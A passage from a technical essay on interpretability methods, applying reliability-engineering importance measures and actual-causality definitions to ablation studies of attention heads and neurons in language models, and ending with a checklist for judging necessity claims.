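Suppose each component of the toy system fails independently with probability 0.1. The behaviour is lost if U fails (0.1) or if P and B both fail (0.01). Subtracting the overlap gives the probability of loss:

$$Q = 0.1 + 0.01 - 0.001 = 0.109.$$

Let $Q_i^{1}$ be this probability when component $i$ has certainly failed, and $Q_i^{0}$ when it certainly works. Stamatelatos and colleagues list four basic measures:

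| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | How much does the risk depend on whether this component works? | $Q_i^1 - Q_i^0$ |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | In what share of losses has a minimal cut set containing this component failed? | $P(\text{such a set has failed})/Q$ |
| Risk achievement worth | How many times greater is the risk if this component has failed? | $Q_i^1/Q$ |
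| Risk reduction worth | How many times smaller is the risk if this component cannot fail? | $Q/Q_i^0$ |

If U has failed, the behaviour is lost, so $Q_U^1 = 1$. If U cannot fail, the behaviour is lost only if P and B both fail, so $Q_U^0 = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. If P has failed, losing either U or B is enough, so $Q_P^1 = 0.1 + 0.1 - 0.01 = 0.19$. If P cannot fail, only U matters, so $Q_P^0 = 0.1$. B has the same values as P.

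| Measure | U | P or B |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Risk achievement worth | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Risk reduction worth | 10.9 | 1.09 |

A component's Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the other components are in a state where this component determines the outcome. Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* calls this a critical state. U determines the outcome unless P and B have both failed, so its importance is 0.99. P determines the outcome only if U works and B has failed, so its importance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

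Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that authors don't always define these measures consistently. Some define the two worths as differences instead of ratios. For U the differences are 0.891 and 0.099, which add up to the Birnbaum importance. Fussell-Vesely importance has a second definition, $(Q - Q_i^0)/Q$, which gives 0.91 for U and 0.08 for P. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) converts Fussell-Vesely importance to risk reduction worth with the formula $1/(1-\text{FV})$. This works only for the second definition, since the first would give U a risk reduction worth of 12.1 instead of 10.9.

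### A random mask instead of a failure rate

Attention heads don't wear out, but in a language model the 0.1 can be the probability of ablating each component. One can ablate components independently with this probability and repeat this many times. $Q$ is then the share of these random masks that destroy the behaviour. This interpretation is a proposal, since the engineering sources don't apply their measures to language models.

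An importance score depends on both the model and the masks, because the experimenter chooses the removal probability. Two researchers can study the same model correctly and rank its heads differently because one removes a tenth of them and the other removes half.

In many cases the choice of measure matters less than the choice of masks. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, showed that if failures are independent, then

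$$Q_i^1 - Q = (1-q_i)\,I_i, \qquad Q - Q_i^0 = q_i\,I_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the component's failure probability and $I_i$ its Birnbaum importance. They recommend the first difference to a saboteur choosing what to break and the second to a defender choosing what to strengthen. If every component has the same removal probability, both differences rank the components in the same order as Birnbaum importance does, and so do the two worths. The equations don't hold in general if one cause removes several components, as when a pruning program deletes whole layers.

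With unequal probabilities, the rankings can reverse. Suppose a pruning program tends to remove components whose individual ablation does little harm. It would almost never remove U, but it would often remove P and B. With removal probabilities of 0.001 for U and 0.2 for each of the others, $Q$ is 0.041 and the measures are:

| Measure | U | P or B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.96 | 0.20 | U |
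| Risk achievement worth | 24.4 | 4.9 | U |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.02 | 0.98 | P and B |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.02 | 41 | P and B |

U ranks first on the first two measures because removing it would be disastrous. But this program hardly ever removes U, and nearly all the losses the program causes come from removing P and B together. Preventing it from removing P or B would therefore make it safer, even though U is the only strictly necessary component.

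Andrews and Lunt unintentionally show how much Fussell-Vesely importance depends on component probabilities. Their written tutorial analyses a tank that overfills and ranks level sensor L1 first of seven components, with an importance of 0.41, but their slides rank it sixth, with 0.004. Both versions list the same cut sets and failure rates but report different probabilities for the top event, so Andrews and Lunt must have used different component probabilities in each.

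### Single ablation as one point on a curve

If every component has the same removal probability $q$, the Birnbaum importances in the toy system are

$$I_U = 1 - q^2, \qquad I_P = I_B = q(1-q).$$

| Removal probability $q$ | U | P or B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, $q = 0$, so all the other components are working and the score is the damage from removing one component, as in ordinary single ablation. P and B score exactly 0 because removing either one has no effect while the other is present. More prompts or more precise measurements wouldn't change these scores.

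The probabilities need not be equal, and in general $I_B = (1-q_U)\,q_P$. If U is intact and P has been removed, $q_U = 0$ and $q_P = 1$, so B scores 1. Conditional co-ablation, which measures B after removing P, therefore uses the same measure as single ablation but applies it to the model in a different state.

When $q = 0.5$, every subset of components is equally likely. Toggling U changes the outcome in three of the four possible states of P and B, and toggling P changes it in one of the four states of U and B. The resulting scores of 0.75 and 0.25 are Banzhaf values, which game theorists use to measure a voter's power by how often that voter's choice changes the result. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, note that reliability engineers call this quantity the Birnbaum structural measure. A component's Banzhaf value is also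 its slope in the linear formula that best fits the outcomes of all the masks, so one can estimate it by regression on random masks.

Averaging over all removal probabilities from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, another measure from game theory:

$$\int_0^1 (1-q^2)\,dq = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 q(1-q)\,dq = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

*Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) attributes this method to Owen and shows that the formula to be integrated can be derived from the minimal path sets. A researcher who already knows the path sets or cut sets of a coherent system can therefore compute the Shapley values without further ablations.

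A component's Shapley value is also the probability that its removal is the one that ends the behaviour when components are removed one at a time in random order. The toy system has six possible orders. Removing U ends the behaviour in four of them, removing P in one (B, P, U) and removing B in one (P, B, U), which again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The same calculation works for a graded behaviour. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured drops of 0.28 without the name movers, 0.30 without the backups and 1.30 without either. The name movers therefore account for a drop of 0.28 if they are removed first and 1.00 if they are removed second, an average of 0.64. The same average for the backups is 0.66. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the 1.30 drop from removing both.

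### What one score per component leaves out

A Shapley or Banzhaf value cannot distinguish interchangeable components from components that are needed together. Suppose a system has only two components, A and B, and each is removed independently with probability $q$. If the behaviour needs both, removing A changes the outcome only when B is present, so A's Birnbaum importance is $1-q$. If either is enough, removing A changes the outcome only when B is also removed, so A's importance is $q$. Both formulas give a Banzhaf value of 0.5, which is the importance at $q = 0.5$, and a Shapley value of 0.5, which is the average importance over all $q$ from 0 to 1.

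Measuring importance at two removal probabilities can separate these cases. As $q$ increases from zero, the importance of a component with a backup rises, while that of a component needed together with others falls. In the toy system, P's score rises from 0 to 0.09 as $q$ goes from 0 to 0.1, and U's score falls slightly. P's score falls again at high $q$ because U is usually missing.

A ranking also doesn't show which components to remove together. Suppose the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {C, D}. If all four components are equally likely to be removed, they have the same score on every measure in this section. But only two of the six possible pairs are cut sets, so a researcher who removed two of the four at random would fail to destroy the behaviour two times out of three.

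Shapley values separate relevant components from irrelevant ones. In a coherent system, a component has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal cut set. P and B therefore score above an irrelevant component, which they do not under single ablation.

A Shapley value averages an input's contribution over contexts, so it can be positive even if the input adds nothing once all the others are known. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) see this as a drawback when the aim is to find which inputs to a statistical model are redundant. In *MinShap*, they replace the average with the minimum, so an input scores above zero only if it helps in every context. They suggest extending the method to attention heads and circuits.

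The extension would wrongly classify U as redundant in the toy system. U is strictly necessary, but it makes no difference when P and B are both missing, so its minimum is 0. Zheng and Raskutti assume that a component that adds nothing in one context also adds nothing when more components are present. That assumption fails whenever components are needed together.

### Rankings used on networks, and their cost

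For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the costs differ enormously:

| Ranking | State of the other heads | Runs over the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | intact | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Single ablation | intact | 145 |
| Shapley value from 100 random orders | many different subsets | about 14,400 |
| Exact Shapley or Banzhaf value | every subset | $2^{144}$ |

Single ablation has a long history in pruning. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads one at a time from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. They also removed all the heads in a layer except one, which tests the remaining head when the rest of its layer's heads are missing.

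*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by how much the model's prediction error rises when that head is masked. In Llama-3, a small group of heads had very large scores, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored close to zero. Stamatelatos and colleagues report a similar concentration in engineering, where many past analyses found that fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the failure probability.

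The paper describes the low-scoring regions as highly redundant. If so, pruning many of those heads at once is risky, because some may back each other up.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) could not locate importance in groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled one another. Ranking neurons individually may therefore produce scores that look precise but mean little.

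Edin and colleagues point out that gradient methods such as EAP avoid the separate forward pass that ablation needs for every connection. But these methods still estimate effects in the intact model, so even a perfect estimate would reproduce only the $q = 0$ row of the toy table.

Shapley values take other states into account, but estimating them from random orders is noisy. With pass-or-fail behaviour, the scores of 144 heads add up to 1, so the average is 0.007. After 100 random orders, the standard error for an average head is 0.008, which is larger than the score itself. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 6,900 orders, or roughly a million runs.

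If the system is coherent, each order contains exactly one head whose removal causes the loss, and repeated halving finds it in about eight runs. The 6,900 orders then take only about 55,000 runs, or 15 hours at one second each.

Some methods reduce the number of runs by ignoring larger groups. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates a head's Shapley value by its own term plus half of each pairwise interaction. For the damage in the toy system, this formula gives 1 for U and 0.5 each for P and B. The true values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the three-way interaction subtracts 1/3 from each score. With three interchangeable heads, the formula would give 0 for all of them. The paper calculates its terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns rather than from ablations, so a low score doesn't show that removing the head is harmless.

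*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses random masks that keep or remove each part with equal probability. It fits a set of decision trees to the results and extracts the most important interactions from the trees. One fit is enough to calculate both Shapley and Banzhaf values. Its experiments on model inputs used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ parts, which would be about 2,100 to 8,300 for 144 heads.

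They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice exam questions. They could prune more heads with it than with a linear model that gave each head a single score. This supports the view that a ranking discards information contained in interactions. The method assumes that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same parts. They checked this for model inputs, where it held in more than 80% of cases.

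Removing half the parts may be too much for a language model. Suppose a behaviour has $m$ strictly necessary components, plus P and its backup B. P decides the outcome only if all $m$ are working and B is missing, so

$$I_P = q\,(1-q)^m.$$

P's score is largest when $q = 1/(m+1)$. In the toy system, $m = 1$, so the best removal probability is 0.5. With ten necessary components, the best probability is 1/11, which gives P a score of 0.035. A probability of 0.5 would give P a score of only 0.0005, about seventy times less, because nearly every run would fail whether or not P was present. A researcher looking for backups should therefore use a low removal probability or keep known necessary components intact.

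### When gradient rankings and ablation rankings disagree

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient and ablation rankings in small transformers with 16 heads and four MLP layers. The models learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, and Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven. The gradient score measured how much the model's error changed with small changes to a component's weights. The ablation score was the accuracy lost when Ye replaced the component's output with its average.

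The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 for reversing lists but only 0.27 for sorting them. Across the ten models trained to sort, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the disagreement.

Ye called a component overrated if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. For sorting, 21 of the 35 overrated heads were in the second of the four layers. Removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

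Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but got the 14 by dividing the joint damage by the average damage from one component, not by the sum for all of them. The ten models averaged 3.5 overrated heads each. If Ye removed all of these together, their separate effects would add up to about 11 points and the joint damage would be about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

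"Overrated" may also be the wrong word. Ye uses single ablation as the standard and concludes that the gradients are wrong. But single ablation underrates interchangeable components, so the gradients may have been right to rank these highly. In a separate test on sorting, removing the two most overrated components reduced accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated, although the results varied widely between models. For reversing lists, removing the underrated pair reduced accuracy more, by 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the overrated pair.

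Ye's results may not apply to larger models, which Ye leaves for future work. They also concern the size of weight gradients, a common guide for pruning. Attribution methods such as EAP multiply a gradient by the change in an activation, so they could agree with ablation more closely than weight gradients do, or less closely.

### Choosing a measure

An explanation of how the intact model produces an answer should start with the components' direct contributions, because an importance measure, like the structure function, doesn't show whether a backup is already writing the answer or only able to do so. Shapley values can then divide responsibility for a loss among components that can replace one another. They give the same score to interchangeable components and components needed together, so the explanation should also include the interaction effects.

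For pruning, the most relevant score is Birnbaum importance at the planned removal rate. If 30% of the components will be removed, $q$ should be 0.3. This gives 0.91 for U and 0.21 for P and B, compared with 1 for U and 0 for P and B in the intact model. The scores also need updating after each round of pruning, because removing P raises B's importance to 1 if U is intact.

The importance ranking also depends on the behaviour used for scoring. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that pruning by scores based on the final answer token destroyed reasoning accuracy but hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A pruned model therefore needs testing on the ability the user wants to keep.

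Risk achievement worth is the natural first ranking for someone who wants to remove a capability, because it identifies the best single component to remove. The top few components need not form a cut set, as the system with cut sets {A, B} and {C, D} shows, so the ranking should only decide the order in which to test combinations. Once some cut sets are known, Fussell-Vesely importance shows which components are involved in most of the losses under a given set of masks, and risk reduction worth shows which component would most often preserve the capability if left in place.

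## Judging and wording a necessity claim

Researchers who rank components often call the top ones necessary. The word covers at least four different claims, and the same measurements can support some of them and refute others. For example, the name movers of GPT-2 small, as a group, are not strictly necessary at a failure threshold of 1.5, but the other three claims in the table below are true of them.

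### Four claims behind one word

The model sentences use results from Wang and colleagues for the MLP layer and from Gong and colleagues for the heads.

| Claim about a component | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Strictly necessary:** nothing else can replace it | Ablating it alone destroys the behaviour | "Ablating the first MLP layer alone makes the wrong name score higher on average." |
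| **Relevant:** it belongs to some minimal cut set | Some set of ablations leaves the behaviour intact, and adding this component destroys it | "Ablating either group leaves the behaviour intact, but ablating both destroys it, so each group is relevant." |
| **Conditionally necessary:** the behaviour needs it once certain other parts have gone | The same two runs, with the other parts named | "With the name movers ablated, ablating the backups too lowers the logit difference from 2.29 to 1.27." |
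| **Actual cause:** it helped to produce this output in the intact model | Its contribution in a normal run, with other parts held at their normal outputs | "In normal runs, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57." |

A paper would also need to state the prompts, the threshold and the replacement value.

Claims of strict necessity, conditional necessity and relevance differ only in which other components are missing. Caltais and colleagues call a failure critical in a given state if it turns a working system into a failed one. In a coherent system, the failure of a strictly necessary component is critical when everything else works. The failure of a conditionally necessary component is critical after the specific damage named in the claim, and the failure of a relevant component is critical after at least one kind of damage.

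In a coherent system, two runs can prove that a component $c$ is relevant, without anyone finding a whole minimal cut set. Suppose the behaviour survives without the set $A$ but fails without $A$ and $c$. Then some minimal cut set lies inside $A \cup \{c\}$, and it must contain $c$, because $A$ contains no cut set. Proving that $c$ is irrelevant is harder, because one has to rule out every such $A$.

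### What caused the output?

A claim about actual causes concerns something that happened, such as the model answering "Mary". The everyday test is whether it would have happened without the supposed cause. That test fails when the model has backups, because it would still have answered "Mary" without the heads that wrote the name.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator intervene on other variables too. On their account, $X$ caused an outcome if three conditions hold. Both $X$ and the outcome occurred, undoing $X$ would undo the outcome under some permitted setting of the other variables, and no smaller part of $X$ would do. There are three versions of the definition, which permit different settings:

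- The original version allows other variables to take values they never had, provided the outcome still occurs with $X$ in place.
- The updated version adds that the outcome must still occur if the investigator makes only some of those changes.
- The modified version only allows the investigator to hold other variables at the values they actually had.

Caltais and colleagues worked out what each version implies for fault trees. They state their theorems for the causes of a failure, but note that swapping the AND and OR gates gives the causes of a success. In the toy system's swapped tree, each event means that a component works, and the minimal cut sets are the system's minimal path sets, {U, P} and {U, B}.

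| Version | Causes of success when U, P and B all work |
|---|---|
| Original | U, P and B, each by itself |
| Updated | U, P and B, each by itself |
| Modified | U by itself, and P and B jointly |

The first two rows follow from the theorem that if every member of a minimal cut set has failed, each member is a cause of the failure under the original and updated versions. After the swap, every member of a minimal path set whose members all work is a cause of success.

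Under the modified version, a cause of success is a smallest set of working components whose loss would end the behaviour. In an intact model, these sets are exactly the minimal cut sets.

All three definitions agree when only one minimal path set is working. If a researcher keeps U and P and ablates everything else, U and P are each a cause of success under all three. Ablating a component inside an isolated circuit can therefore make that component look indispensable even when the full model could replace it.

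The original and updated versions can give different results in the Utrecht example, depending on how the tree is drawn. Suppose the electricity fails and the public ignores the fish, but the operator is ready to act. The lock stays shut because of the electricity, and with the tree described earlier, no version counts the public's inaction as a cause. A second tree, which fails in exactly the same cases, has an AND gate at the top joining "electricity or public fails" to "electricity or operator fails". With this tree, the original version counts the public's inaction as a cause, because every event on the path from it to the top has occurred. The updated version still doesn't, since the lock would have opened if the electricity had worked.

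Other pairs of equivalent trees give different causes even under the updated version. Caltais and colleagues consider this useful, because a gate can represent a real subsystem that someone could repair or break. The modified version depends only on which combinations of basic events cause failure, so equivalent trees always give the same basic events as causes.

### Was the backup active or dormant?

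None of these definitions, applied to a tree of available components, can show whether B was writing the answer or would have done so only if P failed. Philosophers call the second case preemption. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. If both rocks had hit together, this would be overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a case where two routes could each have been enough, but only one operated and the other was prevented from operating.

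To represent the difference, we need variables for what the components do as well as whether they are available. Let $x = 1$ if a component is available and $w = 1$ if it writes the answer, and assume that U works. If P and B always write together, then

$$w_P = x_P, \qquad w_B = x_B.$$

If B writes only when P doesn't, then

$$w_P = x_P, \qquad w_B = x_B \land \lnot w_P.$$

In both cases $w_P \lor w_B = x_P \lor x_B$, so the table of ablations is the same. The second model contains a NOT gate, which puts it outside the theorems of Caltais and colleagues, but the modified definition still applies. We remove P and hold $w_B$ at the value it had in the intact model:

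| Model | Remove P, B free to respond | Remove P, B held at its normal output |
|---|---|---|
| P and B both write | survives | survives |
| B waits for P to fail | survives | lost |

P is the sole cause of the answer if B was dormant, but P and B are a joint cause if both were writing. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the modified definition partly because that definition avoids known problems with preemption.

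Researchers already run this experiment on language models whenever they freeze some components and ablate others. A component's direct effect is the limiting case, in which every later component is frozen. In Gong and colleagues' data, ablating the name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.29 if all the other heads can respond and about 1.72 if the eight backups are frozen. With everything later frozen, one would expect roughly 0.05, which is the intact model's 2.57 minus the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52.

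The name movers as a group caused the right answer, even though the model can still produce it without them. A smaller group of them might also pass the test. The backups were also active, but their direct contribution of 0.57 is only about a fifth of the logit difference, so they could not have produced most of it.

A component that compensates for an ablation may have been working against the answer in the intact model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, one neuron in Gemma 2 lowered the margin in favour of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal, the neuron's contribution to the margin rose to +3.9. Such a neuron is active throughout, but it would be wrong to call it a cause of the intact model's correct verdict.

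Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research relies on counterfactual tests without allowing for their known errors. For example, when several components are each sufficient for an output, these tests can miss all of them. Preemption can hide a component in the same way.

Mueller also warns that dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, in self-repair, ablating P makes B respond, and B's response preserves the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the ablation.

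A component can matter to an intermediate step without changing the output. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but the circuit it reported showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature itself instead of the output, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number lists and increasing sequences. A claim that such an early component is necessary should name the intermediate step it supports as well as the final behaviour.

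### Evidence about a whole group

Many papers report ablating a group and then describe its members as necessary. Makou and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 0% without the circuits they used to choose their search settings, "confirming that the discovered edges [connections] are necessary for the task". The result shows that each circuit is a cut set, but not that any one connection is strictly necessary, and Makou and colleagues themselves argue that individual connections can be dispensable. The evidence supports the wording "the model fails without these connections as a group".

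The company Goodfire showed that Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when a certain group of 18 neurons is removed. Removing 18 random neurons leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91, so the effect depends on which neurons are removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much of such a group is needed, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

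The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz then did the same for all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the first step's answer on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing random groups never did. The smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question.

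On 17 of the 28 questions, two minimal subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. These subsets are minimal cut sets within the chosen twelve neurons, so disabling all the neurons in either one loses the right answer. In a coherent system, the right answer therefore needs at least one working neuron from each subset. This is nearly the reverse of a primary and its backup, which would appear as separate path sets.

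Separate subsets were also more common when the original preference for the correct answer was weaker. They existed on 13 of the 15 questions where that answer led by less than 4 logits, and on 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The replacement both weakened the right answer and promoted the wrong one, so the experiment measures misdirection as well as the loss of information.

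Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why a large effect and a random control aren't enough to establish what information neurons hold. In a smaller model, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those activations were nearly constant. The model relied on that constant output, but there was no evidence that the neurons held information about any particular city.

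### Necessary for one task, or for every task

A component may be necessary for addition only because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They scored either whole components (heads and MLP layers) or single MLP neurons on 1,000 examples of each task. They included a component or neuron in the task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

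They found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with one that shares credit between layers. They then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. The table gives, in percentage points, the average accuracy drop on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Units | Discovery method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
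|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and layers found with EAP-IG mattered for their tasks but weren't specific to them. Zeroing these circuits lowered accuracy more than zeroing random components of the same types did, by 56% of the intact model's accuracy. However, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own.

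The choice of ablation mattered little compared with the choice of unit. The discovery method also changed which components were in the circuit. On average, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%.

Much of the overlap between the tasks' circuits consists of MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Calling such a layer necessary for addition would be accurate, but a reader would also need to know that removing it harms performance on other tasks about as much.

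Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but less consistent between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on one example typically belonged to the circuit for the whole task. A necessity claim can therefore hold for each prompt but not for the task as a whole. Li and Subramani found this in Gemma 2 on the name task, using features that a separate network had extracted from the model's activations. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name.

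### Several circuits for one behaviour

A component can belong to a working circuit and still be replaceable, because the model may contain other working circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues found two circuits for the name task with only 96 connections in common. They also ran their search 20 times. The circuits had about 929 connections each, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. ACDC also returned different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer.

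Different working circuits may contain different minimal path sets, like {U, P} and {U, B} in the toy system. A strictly necessary component belongs to every working circuit, so finding another circuit can rule out candidates but never add any. A component missing from one working circuit may still be relevant. In a coherent system, every member of a minimal path set is relevant.

However, low overlap can exaggerate the number of alternatives. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits are enough by themselves to produce the right name on more than 90% of prompts, and three of those 11 are enough for 86.7%. If 85% accuracy counts as success, all 20 circuits contain the same sufficient set of three connections. Many of the other connections in each circuit may then be unnecessary, and the 20 circuits may not represent 20 different minimal path sets.

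Ablating those three connections in the full model gives clearer evidence:

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | at least 99.8% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

At any threshold between 32% and 99%, each pair is a minimal cut set. Chen, Jin and colleagues are right that none of the three connections is indispensable on its own, but in a coherent system every working circuit would have to keep at least two of them. The result is odd because the three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, so one break should do as much damage as two.

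Coherence is also in doubt here. When the researchers searched separately for each order of the two names, they found working circuits that contain none of the three connections. But the whole model without the three is right on only 31% of prompts, so it can be right on at most 62% for either order if both are equally common. If the separate circuits do better than that, removing more connections besides the three restores the behaviour.

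These results apply to connections, not to whole components. Removing the connection from the input to the first MLP layer barely affects accuracy, but ablating the whole layer reverses the average logit difference.

Two circuits can also differ because the prompts require different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. In the other 93, at least one circuit failed on the other variant's prompts, so the two weren't interchangeable.

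Makou and colleagues found the opposite for their copying task, where circuits for common and rare words worked about equally well on both kinds of word. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Using the same tests, they found that the copying and memory circuits differed in function as well as structure. They also warn against testing a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections the search had selected.

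### Single ablation as a first screen

Testing combinations takes a lot of compute, and Yavuz's results offer some support for using single ablation as a first pass. The summed effects of single neurons explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the noise threshold. But Yavuz chose the neurons mostly for their individual effects, which tends to leave out dormant backups.

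*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a more general defence. It concedes that overdetermination is everywhere in neural networks, but argues that every science that relies on interventions has to deal with it. Language models make this easier than usual, because researchers can rerun the same input as often as they like with different interventions. This is a good argument for properly controlled experiments, including joint ablations.

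In a coherent system, the screen correctly identifies the components that are strictly necessary for the chosen replacement value, but it does not distinguish irrelevant components from those that have a backup.

It can also help to ablate together all the components that seemed unimportant when ablated individually. In a coherent system, if the behaviour survives, all of these components are irrelevant. A minimal cut set with two or more members can't contain a component that is a cut set by itself, so it must consist entirely of components that seemed unimportant individually. If ablating all of those together leaves the behaviour intact, no such cut set exists.

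The toy system fails this test because of P and B, and GPT-2 small fails it too. In the data from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the intact logit difference was about 3.56, and ablating one head lowered it by at most 1.21. If failure means losing half the logit difference, no single head is a cut set, so the screen finds nothing. Ablating all 144 heads together lowers the logit difference by 3.68, so the screen has missed at least one combination.

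The extra test removes most of the model at once, so it depends heavily on coherence. Hadad and colleagues' six-node network passes the test, even though ablating its nodes one at a time makes far too many of them look necessary.

Single ablation is therefore safe for choosing which components to study first, but it is a poor basis for discarding the rest unless the behaviour survives removing them all together and coherence seems to hold.

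### A checklist for readers

1. Does the paper claim that a component is strictly necessary, relevant, conditionally necessary or an actual cause of the output?
2. Did the researchers ablate one component or a group? If they ablated a group, did they restore its members to see which ones mattered?
3. What counts as losing the behaviour, and how strongly did the intact model prefer the right answer?
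4. Does the result hold with another replacement value, including one from a similar prompt?
5. How much damage does the same ablation do to other tasks, and how much does a matched random ablation do to this one?
6. If a component seemed unimportant, which possible backups were still working?
7. Does any other working circuit leave the component out?
8. If the claim is about normal operation, did the researchers measure what the component contributes while other parts keep their normal outputs?
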